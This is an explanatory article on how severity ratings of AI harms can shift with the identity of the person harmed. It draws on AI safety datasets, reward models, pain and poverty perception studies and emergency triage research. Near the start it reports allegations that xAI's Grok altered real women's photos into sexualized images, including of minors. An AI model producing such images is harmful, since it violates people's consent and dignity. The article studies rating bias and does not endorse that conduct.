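# Demographic bias in human severity ratings of AI harms

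## How an AI harm gets a severity rating

A severity rating is a number or category that describes how bad a harm is. AI developers use these ratings to decide what a model should refuse to produce, and policymakers use them to decide which reported harms to address first. The ratings show demographic bias if they change with the identity of the target (the person or group harmed) while the event and its consequences stay the same. They may also change with the identity of the rater. Few experiments have varied only the target of a harm caused by AI, so much of the evidence comes from research on pain, poverty, victimhood and emergency triage.

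### From a report to a number

In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued Musk's company xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), the suit alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok altered real photos of her to show her naked, and that the results circulated on Musk's social media platform, X. St. Clair had already reported the images to X. She says in North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026) that the platform first replied that they did not violate its policies, and then promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. That first reply amounts to a very coarse severity rating with only two values, violation and no violation. It may also have delayed the images' removal. St. Clair claims, in Engadget's *The mother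 of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*, that images stayed up for as long as seven days after she reported them.

St. Clair was one of many people affected. Nolan (2026), in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action*, described a week in which manipulated photos of real people flooded X. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, records the episode as a single entry, *Incident 1329*, which covers sexualized images of both adults and minors.

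The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, scores incidents from that database for severity. It uses an LLM rater, which is a large language model that receives a case and a rating scale in its prompt and returns a rating, as a human rater would. LLM raters are attractive because there may soon be more reports of AI incidents than the available people can read. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two steps. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates each kind of harm using only structured information about those harms, without the commentary from the original reports. The scale in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the model gives a separate rating for each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement, and toxic or malicious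 content. Distress, the harm most people would think of first for a fake nude, has no category of its own and has to be rated under another, such as privacy infringement.

The scores then feed public dashboards, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the 2026 World Disasters Report among the publications that have drawn on the tracker. Time reports that the researchers also hope policymakers will use the tracker to sort large numbers of reports and spot trends. Each score rates an incident as a whole, so nobody can tell from it how severe the harm to a particular woman was.

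### What raters look at, and on what scale

Researchers who build safety datasets usually ask people to rate a prompt (the request a user types) or an output (the model's response) rather than an incident. Raters can read what happened after an incident, but they have to guess what would follow from an output, and if they are rating a prompt, they have to imagine the output as well.

The DIVE dataset, introduced in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), contains 637 raters' harm ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images. Each rater saw about 50 of the images, along with the prompts that produced them. They scored each image from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure". Neither question is specifically about harm to the person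 in the picture. A rater could give a fake nude a 1 because the image hardly bothers them, without forming any view of how it affected the woman it shows.

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public red-teaming challenge whose participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that led image models to produce harmful pictures. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can record and fix the failures. Red-teamers decide which failures enter the record, and raters later grade their submissions. Rastogi and colleagues then favoured images on which raters with safety training had disagreed, so DIVE contains many borderline cases.

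*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders. Raters were to use their own values for everything in between. The study used prompts rather than outputs because prompts don't depend on any one model and safety filters usually check them. Raters therefore learn about the target, if any, only from the prompt's wording. For example, the study's materials include a request for help manipulating an elderly relative into handing over assets. A rater would know only that the victim is an elderly relative.

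PKU-SafeRLHF uses words in place of numbers. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, sorted harmful question-and-answer pairs into three levels, according to the impact of the harm and the response it calls for:

| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight personal discomfort or a small, local effect; no law broken | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; hard to undo quickly | Professional or government help |
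| Severe | Falls on groups, with large-scale casualties or losses | National or international resources |

A fake nude of one named person cannot be rated "severe", the top level, however much it harms her, because that level requires harm to a group. A rater who expects her to be embarrassed for a week can justify "minor". A rater who expects lasting anxiety or depression has to choose "moderate", because Ji and colleagues list that as an example of moderate psychological harm. The rating therefore depends on a guess about how much she will suffer, which is one point where her identity could affect it.

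The same word can also mean different things on different scales. An older scale in the AI Incident Database applies "severe" to harm that kills or gravely injures a small number of people, but Ji and colleagues could rate the same harm "moderate". Similarly, Mylius says that a 3 for financial loss and a 3 for privacy infringement in the MIT tracker are not meant to be equally bad.

Ratings like these also shape how models behave, often by way of a reward model. This is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. Typically raters see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a score R so that

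P(a rater prefers response 1 to response 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 point gives about 0.73. Ji and colleagues trained one such model for helpfulness. They trained a second, which they call a cost model, on judgments of which response is more harmful and on whether each response is harmful at all. The minor, moderate and severe labels went into a separate filter that grades conversations. Some of the human judgment behind all this had help from a machine, because GPT-4 suggested labels and the annotators refined them.

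### The parts of a rating

A simple model separates the things that can move a rating:

rating = severity of the event + rater effect + target effect + match effect + noise

Severity is the part of the rating that comes from the event and its consequences. The rater effect is a rater's general tendency to score high or low, whoever the target is. The target effect is the change due to the target's identity when the event and its consequences are the same. The match effect depends on the combination of rater and target, for example a few extra points when both belong to the same group. Noise is the remaining variation, from causes such as inattention or mood, and would differ if the same person rated the same case on another day.

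Suppose someone makes and spreads the same kind of fake nude of each of two women, A, who is rich, and B, who is poor, with the same consequences for both. Five raters score both cases from 0 to 100. The severity of the event is 54. All five raters subtract 8 points for B (a target effect of −8) and nothing for A, and each adds 5 points for a woman from their own income group. These numbers are invented.

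| Rater | Rater effect | Match effect (A / B) | Noise (A / B) | Rating of A's case | Rating of B's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rich | +10 | +5 / 0 | +4 / −5 | 73 | 51 |
| 2, rich | −10 | +5 / 0 | −3 / +2 | 46 | 38 |
| 3, poor | +6 | 0 / +5 | +6 / +3 | 66 | 60 |
| 4, poor | −6 | 0 / +5 | −2 / −6 | 46 | 39 |
| 5, neither | 0 | 0 / 0 | +5 / +1 | 59 | 47 |
| Average | 0 | +2 / +2 | +2 / −1 | 58 | 47 |

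The averages differ by 11 points, of which 8 come from the target effect and 3 from noise. Rastogi and colleagues note that real safety evaluations often use three to five ratings per item, which evaluators average and then convert to "safe" or "unsafe". With a cut-off at 50, the panel would label A's case unsafe and B's safe.

More raters would reduce the noise in the average. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise in an average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is about 4.5 points for five raters and 0.45 for five hundred. With five hundred raters in the same mix, A's average would settle near 56 and B's near 48. The 8-point gap would remain because every rater shares it. The match effect cancels in this example because the panel has as many rich raters as poor ones. If all the raters were rich, the averages would settle at 59 and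 46, and adding more rich raters would not remove the extra 5 points.

The rater effects cancel because the same five people rated both cases. If one panel had rated A's case and another B's, any difference in the panels' strictness would also have been part of the gap.

Both noise and rater effects can be large. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rate the severity of ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This figure is rough because it comes from only two people and ten incidents, and it doesn't separate noise from one reviewer being stricter than the other. Li and colleagues object to treating all such disagreement as noise to be averaged out, because some of it reflects stable differences in what people value. In the model, those differences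 are part of the rater and match effects.

The model is a simplification, because real scales have ends, so a case already at 100 can't be rated higher, and because a target effect might be large for one kind of harm and absent for another. Also, no one can observe severity on its own. The example put A's target effect at zero, but a severity of 46 with target effects of +8 for A and zero for B would produce the same ratings. Comparing two targets can therefore show that raters treat them differently, but not whether they overrate the harm to one or underrate the harm to the other.

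### When a gap is a bias

Bias here means a different rating for the same event with the same consequences. In the model, this bias is a target effect or a match effect. A rater who is strict with everyone is not biased in this sense.

Whether a difference in ratings is bias depends on what counts as "the same event". North State Journal reports that one of the images in St. Clair's complaint showed her in a bikini with swastikas. St. Clair is Jewish, and a rater who scores the image higher for this reason is not showing bias. The swastikas are an attack on her in a way they would not be for most other women, so this is a different event from a similar image of one of them.

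Her case is also not evidence that X's moderators were biased for or against her. Testing that would require showing the same moderators the same images with another woman's face. DIVE, PluriHarms and PKU-SafeRLHF provide direct evidence of how people rate AI harms, but they have the same limitation, because none of them holds an event fixed and changes only its target.

Suppose raters in an experiment scored a fake nude of a poor woman 8 points lower in severity than one of a rich woman. They might believe the poor woman will suffer less, perhaps because she has been through worse. If the two women are in fact equally distressed, that belief is false, and evidence about how people in the poor woman's position react could correct it.

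A gap in ratings can also come from a true difference in vulnerability, though with these two women that difference would more likely make the harm to the poor woman more severe. A rich woman can pay a lawyer to get the images taken down, while a poor woman who loses her job over them may also lose her home. Raters who allow for this are responding to consequences, so the difference belongs in the severity term and is not bias. But raters seldom know whether a particular woman has savings, so they rely on their beliefs about poor people in general, which may be accurate on average but wrong about her. An experimenter who wants to measure bias therefore has to spell out the consequences for each target.

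Or the raters might agree that both women suffer equally and still think that one of them counts for more. Few people would defend weighting people by wealth, but many would defend giving a child more weight than an adult, and some philosophers hold that a given loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off. All of these are bias by the definition used here, though the word is harsh for some of them. The raters have no fact wrong, and better data on suffering would not change their ratings. Whether a safety dataset or a regulator should adopt their weighting is an ethical question.

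The rating is 8 points lower whether the raters misjudge how much she suffers or give her suffering less weight. To tell which is happening, researchers would need at least to ask raters how much they expect each woman to suffer, and to have some independent evidence of how much such women actually suffer.

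## Beliefs about who suffers more from the same event

In many experiments, psychologists have asked people how much they expect someone to suffer from an event, such as a stubbed toe or an insult from a boss. Typically, the researchers change only the person it happens to. None of the experiments involved AI, but someone rating the harm of a fake nude has to make the same kind of guess about a stranger.

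### Race and pain

Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, asked 240 white Americans to imagine 18 painful situations, from a paper cut to a hand slammed in a car door. Participants first rated how much each would hurt them, from 1 (not painful) to 4 (extremely painful). They then saw a photo of a Black or a white person and rated how much each would hurt that person. Those who saw a Black person rated that person's pain about half a standard deviation lower than those who saw a white person did.

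Photos of different people differ in more than race. For example, other people had rated the Black faces as more threatening, and participants might expect anyone who looks threatening to feel less pain. So in another experiment, Trawalter and colleagues blended a Black face with a white one and told some participants that the person was Black and others that the person was white. The 60 participants in the main analysis gave pain ratings about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower when they thought the person was Black. Since both groups saw the same faces, only the label can explain the gap.

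These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on how the researchers analysed the data. Trawalter and colleagues adjusted for things like age and gender, and for how much pain participants expected to feel themselves. Adjusting for participants' own expected pain is reasonable, because some people rate everything as painful. But without the adjustments, the gap was statistically significant (too large to put down easily to chance) in only two of the six experiments, and not in the one with the blended faces. They also tested 43 nurses and nursing students, who expected Black people to feel less pain too. That gap was no longer significant when the researchers added back the participants they had excluded, most of whom had guessed the study's hypothesis.

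Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Trawalter and colleagues analysed injury reports from the 2010 and 2011 seasons of the NFL, the American professional football league. In these reports, team staff classified each injured player as out, doubtful, questionable or probable for the next game. Staff rated injured Black players as more likely to play than white players with the same type of injury, position and experience. The gap was small, about an eighth of a step on the four-step scale, and there was none for concussions, for which teams had to use a standardised test. Trawalter and colleagues acknowledge that Black players may be more willing to play while hurt, so the gap need not come from a belief about pain.

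The gap may be a match effect, meaning that the white participants in the experiments felt more for people of their own race. If so, Black participants should show the reverse. In 2012, Trawalter and colleagues reported that 35 Black participants also expected Black people to feel less pain than white people. *Correction* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2016) reduced that sample to 27, and the gap in the smaller sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.097, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

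In *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?*, Lin, Drain and colleagues pooled 40 experiments from one laboratory that studies how people read pain in faces, with 6,252 participants in total. Both Black and white participants saw pain less readily on Black faces. This makes a target effect, which depends on the race of the person being judged, more likely than a match effect, which depends on whether the rater and that person share a race. However, the experiments would share any flaws in the laboratory's methods.

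People can also judge one group less accurately without rating it lower on average. The psychologist E. Paige Lloyd and colleagues ran six studies with 904 participants, some of them medical staff. In four of the studies, participants watched videos of people in real or faked pain. According to SPSP's *Medical Providers Less Able to Detect Authentic Pain Among Black People*, participants were worse at telling real pain from faked pain when the person was Black. If the same happened with AI harms, raters would be worse at telling serious cases from minor ones when the person harmed is Black, and comparing average ratings would not show this.

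Raters in other countries may not share American beliefs. Liu, Chuang and Wang (2024), in *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, showed 162 Chinese adults 48 photos of Black, white and East Asian people with pained expressions. The observers rated East Asian people's pain lowest, about 1 point below white people's and 1.5 points below Black people's on a scale from 0 to 10, after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each face showed pain. They rated Black people's pain higher than white people's, but the difference was not significant.

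The Chinese observers gave their own group the lowest ratings, the opposite of what group loyalty would produce. Liu and colleagues suggest that observers expected East Asians to hide pain, so the same grimace may have looked exaggerated on an East Asian face. Because every observer was Chinese, it is unclear whether the low ratings depended on the group shown (a target effect) or on the observer belonging to the same group (a match effect). People elsewhere might also have rated the East Asian faces lowest.

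### Why people expect less pain

Studies conflict on whether prejudice explains the American results. Trawalter and colleagues found that white participants who scored higher on measures of racial prejudice did not show a larger gap. Qu-Lee, Drain and colleagues (2019), in *Does Race Shape the Visual Perception of Painful Facial Expressions?*, pooled 24 of their laboratory's experiments and found that bias in recognizing pain on faces was associated with both explicit racial bias and dehumanization, which means seeing a group as less than fully human. Both findings could be right, because predicting pain from a description is a different task from recognizing it on a face. Rating an AI harm from a written report or prompt is more like the first task.

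Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, tested another explanation, false beliefs about biology. They had 222 white medical students and residents read two cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. The participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. They then rated the truth of 11 false statements, including one that Black people have thicker skin than white people. About half rated one or more of the statements "possibly true" or higher.

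Pain ratings for Black and white patients did not differ significantly overall, but this average combined two opposite biases. Trainees with many false beliefs (one standard deviation more than average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, while those with few false beliefs rated it about half a point higher. A panel of raters could therefore show no average target effect even though many of its members are biased, and the result from a panel of three to five would depend heavily on who was on it.

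The two groups of trainees differed mainly in how they rated the white patient. Those with many false beliefs rated that patient's pain higher, so their bias may have come more from seeing white people as fragile than from seeing Black people as tough.

Differences in pain ratings did not always lead to differences in treatment recommendations. Trainees with many false beliefs were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient than for the white one. Those with few false beliefs recommended the right treatment about equally often for both patients, even though they had rated the white patient's pain lower. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that these trainees may have been compensating for racial disparities they knew about, or may have known that Black patients tend to report more pain.

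People may also believe that a hard life toughens a person, and that Black people have had harder lives. In one of Trawalter and colleagues' experiments, 104 participants rated how privileged a Black or white person was and how much pain that person would feel. They thought the Black person had faced more hardship, and they expected people who had faced more hardship to feel less pain. Once the researchers took perceived privilege into account, race no longer predicted the pain ratings. This is a correlation, so participants might instead have expected less pain for some other reason and described the person's life as hard because of that expectation.

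Trawalter and colleagues then varied status directly. They asked 245 participants to imagine that someone (their boss, a colleague or a subordinate) had accidentally stapled his or her own hand with an industrial stapler. They originally reported that participants expected the boss to feel more pain than the subordinate, but in a 2016 correction they reported that this planned comparison was not significant. They found a significant difference only in an unplanned comparison of the boss with the other two combined, and the effect of status disappeared when they included everyone they had excluded. The experiment therefore adds little support for the idea that status explains the racial gap.

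Adults seem to apply the same reasoning to young children. *Racial bias in perceptions of children's pain*, by Summers, Pitts and Lloyd, reports seven experiments in which adults expected Black children aged 4 to 6 to feel less pain than white children. The participants included elementary school teachers. The Society for Pediatric Pain Medicine quotes the paper's conclusion that adults believed Black children "had lived harder lives and thus were less sensitive to pain".

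*Racialized bias in pediatric pain* (2025) found no meaningful difference between pain ratings for Black and white children. In the study, 80 white parents, about two-thirds of them in the United Kingdom, rated the pain on computer-generated children's faces. The average was 4.50 out of 10 for Black children and 4.57 for white children. On average, these parents also did not believe that white people feel pain more easily than Black people, a belief that might have produced a gap. They could also see the child's expression. A rater who reads that a chatbot has insulted a child cannot, and may rely more on assumptions about the child's life.

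### Poverty and thick skin

The effect of hardship is easier to test with poverty than with race, because an experimenter can write the hardship into the description. Cheek and Shafir (2020), in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty*, told participants about a person called Jordan from a large American city. In one version, Jordan's family often struggled to pay for food and rent, while in the other, Jordan's parents had well-paid jobs and the family never had such trouble. Participants rated how upsetting, annoying, intolerable or hurtful Jordan would find 11 events, including a badly cooked takeaway, mockery from a boss and a false accusation of shoplifting.

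In the first study, 214 participants gave an average of 5.95 out of 10 when Jordan was poor and 7.69 when Jordan was better off. The photo in that study showed a white person. In three more studies it showed a Black, Asian or Latino person, and the gap was about the same or a little larger. Cheek and Shafir call this the thick skin bias, the belief that the same bad event hurts poorer people less. They ran 18 studies and found the bias in all 15 that asked about bad events. The table gives some of the averages, though the events differed between groups.

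| Raters | Number | Poor target | Better-off target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 214 | 5.95 | 7.69 | 1.74 |
| Professional chefs | 44 | 4.61 | 6.64 | 2.03 |
| Social workers and students of social work | 89 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.37 |
| Trainee therapists | 37 | 4.97 | 6.99 | 2.02 |
| Teachers at a conference | 53 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 1.24 |
| Teachers across the US | 156 | 6.47 | 7.26 | 0.79 |
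| National sample, events equally unexpected for rich and poor | 772 | 5.94 | 6.90 | 0.96 |
| National sample, events more expected for the poor | 772 | 7.03 | 7.73 | 0.70 |

Social workers and therapists showed the bias even though they meet people in distress in their training or work. The national sample is probably the best guide to the size of the bias, because it was large and represented the US population. Its gaps of 0.7 to 1 point are about half as large as those among online participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, they would be 7 to 10 points, which happens to be close to the 8 points in the invented example of the two fake nudes. The real gap for an AI harm could be larger or smaller, since these participants rated other kinds of events.

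In another study, Cheek and Shafir added a version that gave no information about Jordan's money. The average ratings were 6.03 for the poor Jordan, 6.97 for the neutral one and 7.90 for the better-off one. Poverty lowered the ratings about as much as wealth raised them, so the gap doesn't come only from a belief that rich people are delicate.

The gap between rich and poor remained for events that a separate group of people had judged equally unexpected for both, such as a near miss with a speeding car. This suggests the gap didn't arise only because participants thought poor people expect bad things to happen and are therefore less upset by them.

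In one study, participants rated people who had grown up either rich or poor and had spent the past year either rich or poor. They thought a single year of poverty made someone from a rich family much harder to hurt, but a year of wealth made no difference to their ratings of someone who had grown up poor. They also rated a poor five-year-old as harder to hurt than a better-off one (5.70 versus 7.79).

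### Whether poorer people really suffer less

Cheek and Shafir review research suggesting that, contrary to the belief in thick skin, repeated hardship tends to make later misfortunes harder to bear. They accept that mild, temporary hardship can sometimes make people more resilient if they feel in control and overcome it, but poverty is usually neither mild nor temporary.

Many of the events participants rated would have worse consequences for a poor person. If the heating breaks in winter, someone with money can go to a hotel. A rater who thought about this should rate the harm to the poor person higher, but participants rated it lower. For these events, the bias is larger than the measured gap, because unbiased ratings would have differed in the other direction.

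Participants in most of the studies also rated how bad the events would be for themselves, using the same scale and events that were used for Jordan. Poorer participants did not expect to be less upset than richer ones. If anything, they expected to be more upset, most clearly in the national sample, which had the widest range of incomes. People don't always know how they would react, but these ratings suggest that poorer participants did not see themselves as tougher.

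But they thought *other* poor people had it. Cheek and Shafir found no consistent relation between participants' own income or class and the size of the bias. The bias therefore seems to depend on who is being judged, not on whether the rater shares their class, so a panel with more poor raters would probably still show it.

### Harassment and abuse

*People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* (Cheek, Bandt-Law and Sinclair, 2023) reports four studies of harms closer to the fake nude, with 3,052 participants. The studies described a low-income or a high-income woman, using much the same details about money as the Jordan studies. In the domestic abuse scenarios, her partner insulted, threatened or assaulted her, and in the sexual harassment scenarios, a coworker made sexual comments. Participants thought both would distress the low-income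 woman less. The researchers write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that this was true for white, Black, East Asian and Latina women.

*Harassment and abuse perceived to harm poor women less* (Cheek, 2023) reports that participants who varied in age, gender and income rated the harm as lower when the woman was poor. They also thought that a bystander had less need to step in and that she needed less support from friends and family. If moderators judge sexual deepfakes the same way, they might see less urgency in taking down a poor woman's images, although the participants in these studies were not deciding real cases.

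Cheek and colleagues speculate in the SPSP article that the bias may have shaped American law. They write that legal precedent requires behaviour to be more severe before it counts as harassment in lower-wage workplaces, on the assumption that such behaviour does less harm there. Such a rule would work like a rating scale on which poor women's cases need to be worse to get the same label.

Participants rated the low-income women as warmer and friendlier than the high-income women, which makes contempt an unlikely explanation. Other evidence also counts against dehumanization. If people thought that the poor had weaker feelings in general, they should also expect the poor to enjoy good events less. Cheek and Shafir tested this with events such as a surprise gift or a compliment from a boss, and participants expected the poor Jordan to be more pleased than the better-off one (8.16 against 7.41).

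In *Thicker-skinned but still human*, Cheek (2024) ran four preregistered studies to test whether various subtle and blatant forms of dehumanization explain why people expect bad events to harm poorer people less. Participants showed this bias even when they saw poorer people as no less human. They thought that poorer people had adapted more to hardship, and this belief statistically accounted for at least part of the bias. The questions were mostly about how much someone would suffer, so the studies can't show whether participants would also give a poor person's suffering less weight.

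### Gender and the typical victim

In many situations, people see women as easier to hurt than men, which can raise severity ratings for harms to women and lower them for harms to men. Gender bias therefore does not always work against the group with less power.

The usual explanation is moral typecasting, the tendency to see people in a moral event as either agents who act or victims who suffer. Heterodox Academy's *Episode 40* (2018) describes the underlying template as an intentional wrongdoer and a vulnerable victim, and people judge an act to be more immoral the better it fits that template. If people more easily see women as victims and men as wrongdoers, the same act will seem worse when a man does it to a woman.

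*Man up and take it* (Reynolds, Howard and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies across four countries, with 3,137 participants. When participants read about someone who had been harmed, they tended to assume the person was a woman, especially if the description used the word "victim". They also saw animated shapes as male when the shapes did harm and as female when the shapes were harmed. In another study, participants saw a female employee who complained of harassment as more of a victim than a male employee who made identical claims.

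The result most relevant to severity ratings is that participants expected an ambiguous joke to cause a woman more pain than a man. This could be a target effect, or the event itself could differ, because a joke that a man can shrug off may remind a woman of a long series of similar remarks. The identical harassment complaints have the same problem. The results from animated shapes avoid it because a shape has no history, but they show only whom people imagine as a victim, not how badly they think the victim was hurt.

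People can see women as natural victims without taking their complaints more seriously. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers gave women lower pain ratings than men for similar expressions of pain, and in which people thought women were more likely to exaggerate. A rater may expect an event to hurt a woman more but still discount her account of how much it hurt. Raters could then judge the same harm as more severe for women than for men when they read a short description, but less severe when they rely on the victim's own report. In Liu and colleagues' own study, the Chinese observers believed that women are more sensitive to pain and more willing to report it, but they rated men's and women's faces alike.

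Later work looked at whether people accept harm to men more readily. *Research examines how gender impacts choices* (Peat, 2023) describes three studies by Maja Graso, Tania Reynolds and Karl Aquino on policies and treatments with harmful side effects. In one scenario, a treatment for chronic pain might relieve it in one sex and worsen it in the other. The researchers randomly varied which sex would benefit and which would be harmed. Participants supported these measures more when women benefited and men were harmed than in the reverse case.

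Almost all of this gap came from female participants, while men were about equally willing to accept harm to either sex. This suggests that the gap is at least partly a match effect, in which case a panel's rating could depend on how many of its members are women. The gap was also larger among people who more strongly endorsed feminism or egalitarianism. Reynolds suggests that they may see harm to men as fair because men have long had the advantage. People who reason this way may be giving men's suffering less weight, not necessarily believing that men suffer less. The scenarios also changed which sex was helped along with which was harmed, so participants may have cared more about helping women than about which sex came to harm.

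Political views may affect beliefs about who is vulnerable. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that liberals and conservatives both care about harm but differ in whom they assume to be vulnerable to it. In their account, liberals see marginalised groups, such as undocumented immigrants, as much more vulnerable than powerful ones, such as police officers, while conservatives see people as more equally vulnerable. If so, two raters could agree on what a chatbot said and on how bad suffering is, but still rate an insult aimed at an immigrant differently because one of them expects it to hurt more.

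### When race, class and gender combine

Not all women benefit equally from the tendency to see women as victims. *Narrow Prototypes and Neglected Victims*, by Goh, Bandt-Law and colleagues, reports 11 preregistered experiments with 4,065 participants on how people picture sexual harassment. In one, students read about a woman whose boss had either groped her or bumped into her, and then drew her. The researchers expected students who read about the groping to draw a more stereotypically feminine woman. Across the five experiments of this kind, participants' mental image of a harassment victim overlapped with their image of a typical woman.

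As a result, participants were less likely to call the same behaviour harassment when the woman had less stereotypically feminine looks, interests or traits. Participants in two further experiments, with 272 and 590 people, also found such a woman's complaint less credible and thought the harassment had done her less psychological harm. In *The sexual harassment victim prototype paradox*, Bandt-Law reports on 25 studies and finds that people are also less likely to picture Black women than white women, and transgender women than cisgender women, as victims of harassment. A study that compared only men with women would miss these differences.

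The effects of race and class on expected suffering do not simply add together. In Cheek and Shafir's national sample, participants rated events that were equally unexpected for rich and poor people. They expected these events to hurt a poor Black person and a poor white person about equally, but thought a better-off Black person would suffer less than a better-off white person. As a result, ratings were 0.71 standard deviations lower for poor white targets than for better-off white targets, while the same gap among Black targets was only 0.28.

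Cheek and Shafir think that participants didn't fully believe the Black target was well off. In a supplementary study, people judged the better-off Black person to be of somewhat lower social class than the better-off white person, although the descriptions were identical. If this is right, the racial gap came from assumptions about money, and describing a comfortable life in a report could raise the severity rating less for a Black woman than for a white woman.

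Racial and gender biases do not always combine as expected. Liu and colleagues did not find that Chinese observers underrated East Asian women's pain in particular, though they had predicted this because people associate East Asians with femininity. So adding up the gaps for race, class and gender from separate studies cannot give the bias in ratings of a fake nude of, say, a poor Black woman. Researchers would have to vary all three in the same experiment.

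## Emergency triage: severity ratings by trained staff

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse rates how urgent the case is, and the rating helps decide who sees a doctor first. Triage is the best-studied example of people rating severity as part of their job. The nurses have training and a written protocol, and researchers can compare their ratings with what later happened to the patients. None of this evidence is about AI harms, but people who rate AI harms often have less training and looser instructions, so a bias that persists in triage could well appear in their ratings too.

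### The Emergency Severity Index

About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives nurses four questions to answer in order.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. Someone who has stopped breathing gets level 1, and the nurse has little room for judgment.

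If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. If the answer to any of these is yes, the patient is assigned level 2. Nurses have the most discretion at this step. The handbook lists examples of high-risk situations, such as signs of a stroke, but nurses have to recognise others themselves. A pain score of 7 or more out of 10 is a reason to consider level 2 but doesn't require it. For example, a patient with a broken bone and a pain score of 10 can wait, while one with severe pain from a kidney stone should get level 2. Nurses also have to check the patient's report of pain against what they observe, so a racial bias in judging pain could affect the level. The handbook cites research in which nurses got this step right only about 43% of the time.

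For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need, such as lab tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Nurses base the prediction partly on similar patients they have seen. If doctors have tended to order fewer tests for one group, a nurse who predicts correctly could still rate that group's patients as less urgent than equally ill patients from another group.

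Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs of patients likely to be assigned levels 3 to 5. An adult heart rate above 100, for example, is a reason to reconsider the level. The cut-off is objective, but the nurse still decides whether to change it. In one of the handbook's worked examples, a woman with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3.

The handbook describes version 5. Most of the research is on earlier versions, but the flowchart in AHRQ's *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* has the same first three steps. Version 5 dropped two questions from the second step because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels based on how many beds were free.

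### Checking the levels against later care

To judge whether a nurse chose the wrong severity level, researchers need a separate measure of how ill the patient was. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) used the care that patients later received as this measure. The study analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020.

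A team of doctors and nurses first sorted treatments by how critical they were. In the table below, an "immediate" intervention is a lifesaving one performed within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator or moving them to intensive care. An "urgent" intervention is either a lifesaving one performed after the first hour or one of several other critical treatments. Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than their condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one.

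| Level given | Undertriage if the patient | Overtriage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | used fewer than two types of resource and had no immediate or urgent intervention |
| 2 | had an immediate intervention | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | had an immediate or urgent intervention | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | used two or more types of resource, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | used no resources |
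| 5 | used any resource, had any listed intervention or entered hospital | (not possible) |

By these definitions, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. Few visits involve a critical illness, so the undertriage rate can be low even if nurses often underrate critically ill patients. Nurses gave a level of 1 or 2 to 65.9% of patients who had an immediate or urgent intervention. The rest got levels 3 to 5, including some patients with septic shock and some with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs.

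Sax and colleagues then compared groups of patients, adjusting for factors including age, other illnesses, vital signs and hospital. The table shows how much higher or lower each group's risk was.

| Comparison | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients with white patients | +18% | +5% |
| Hispanic patients with white patients | +1% (not significant) | −1% |
| Women with men | −19% | −6% |
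| Patients whose main language was not English with the rest | −5% | −4% |
| Patients from a poorer neighbourhood (by one standard deviation) | +3% | +1% |

Sax and colleagues list Hispanic patients in their discussion among those with higher rates of mistriage, but the adjusted risks were almost the same as for white patients. The widest gap they report is between Black men and white women, with Black men having a 41% higher risk of undertriage and a 10% higher risk of overtriage.

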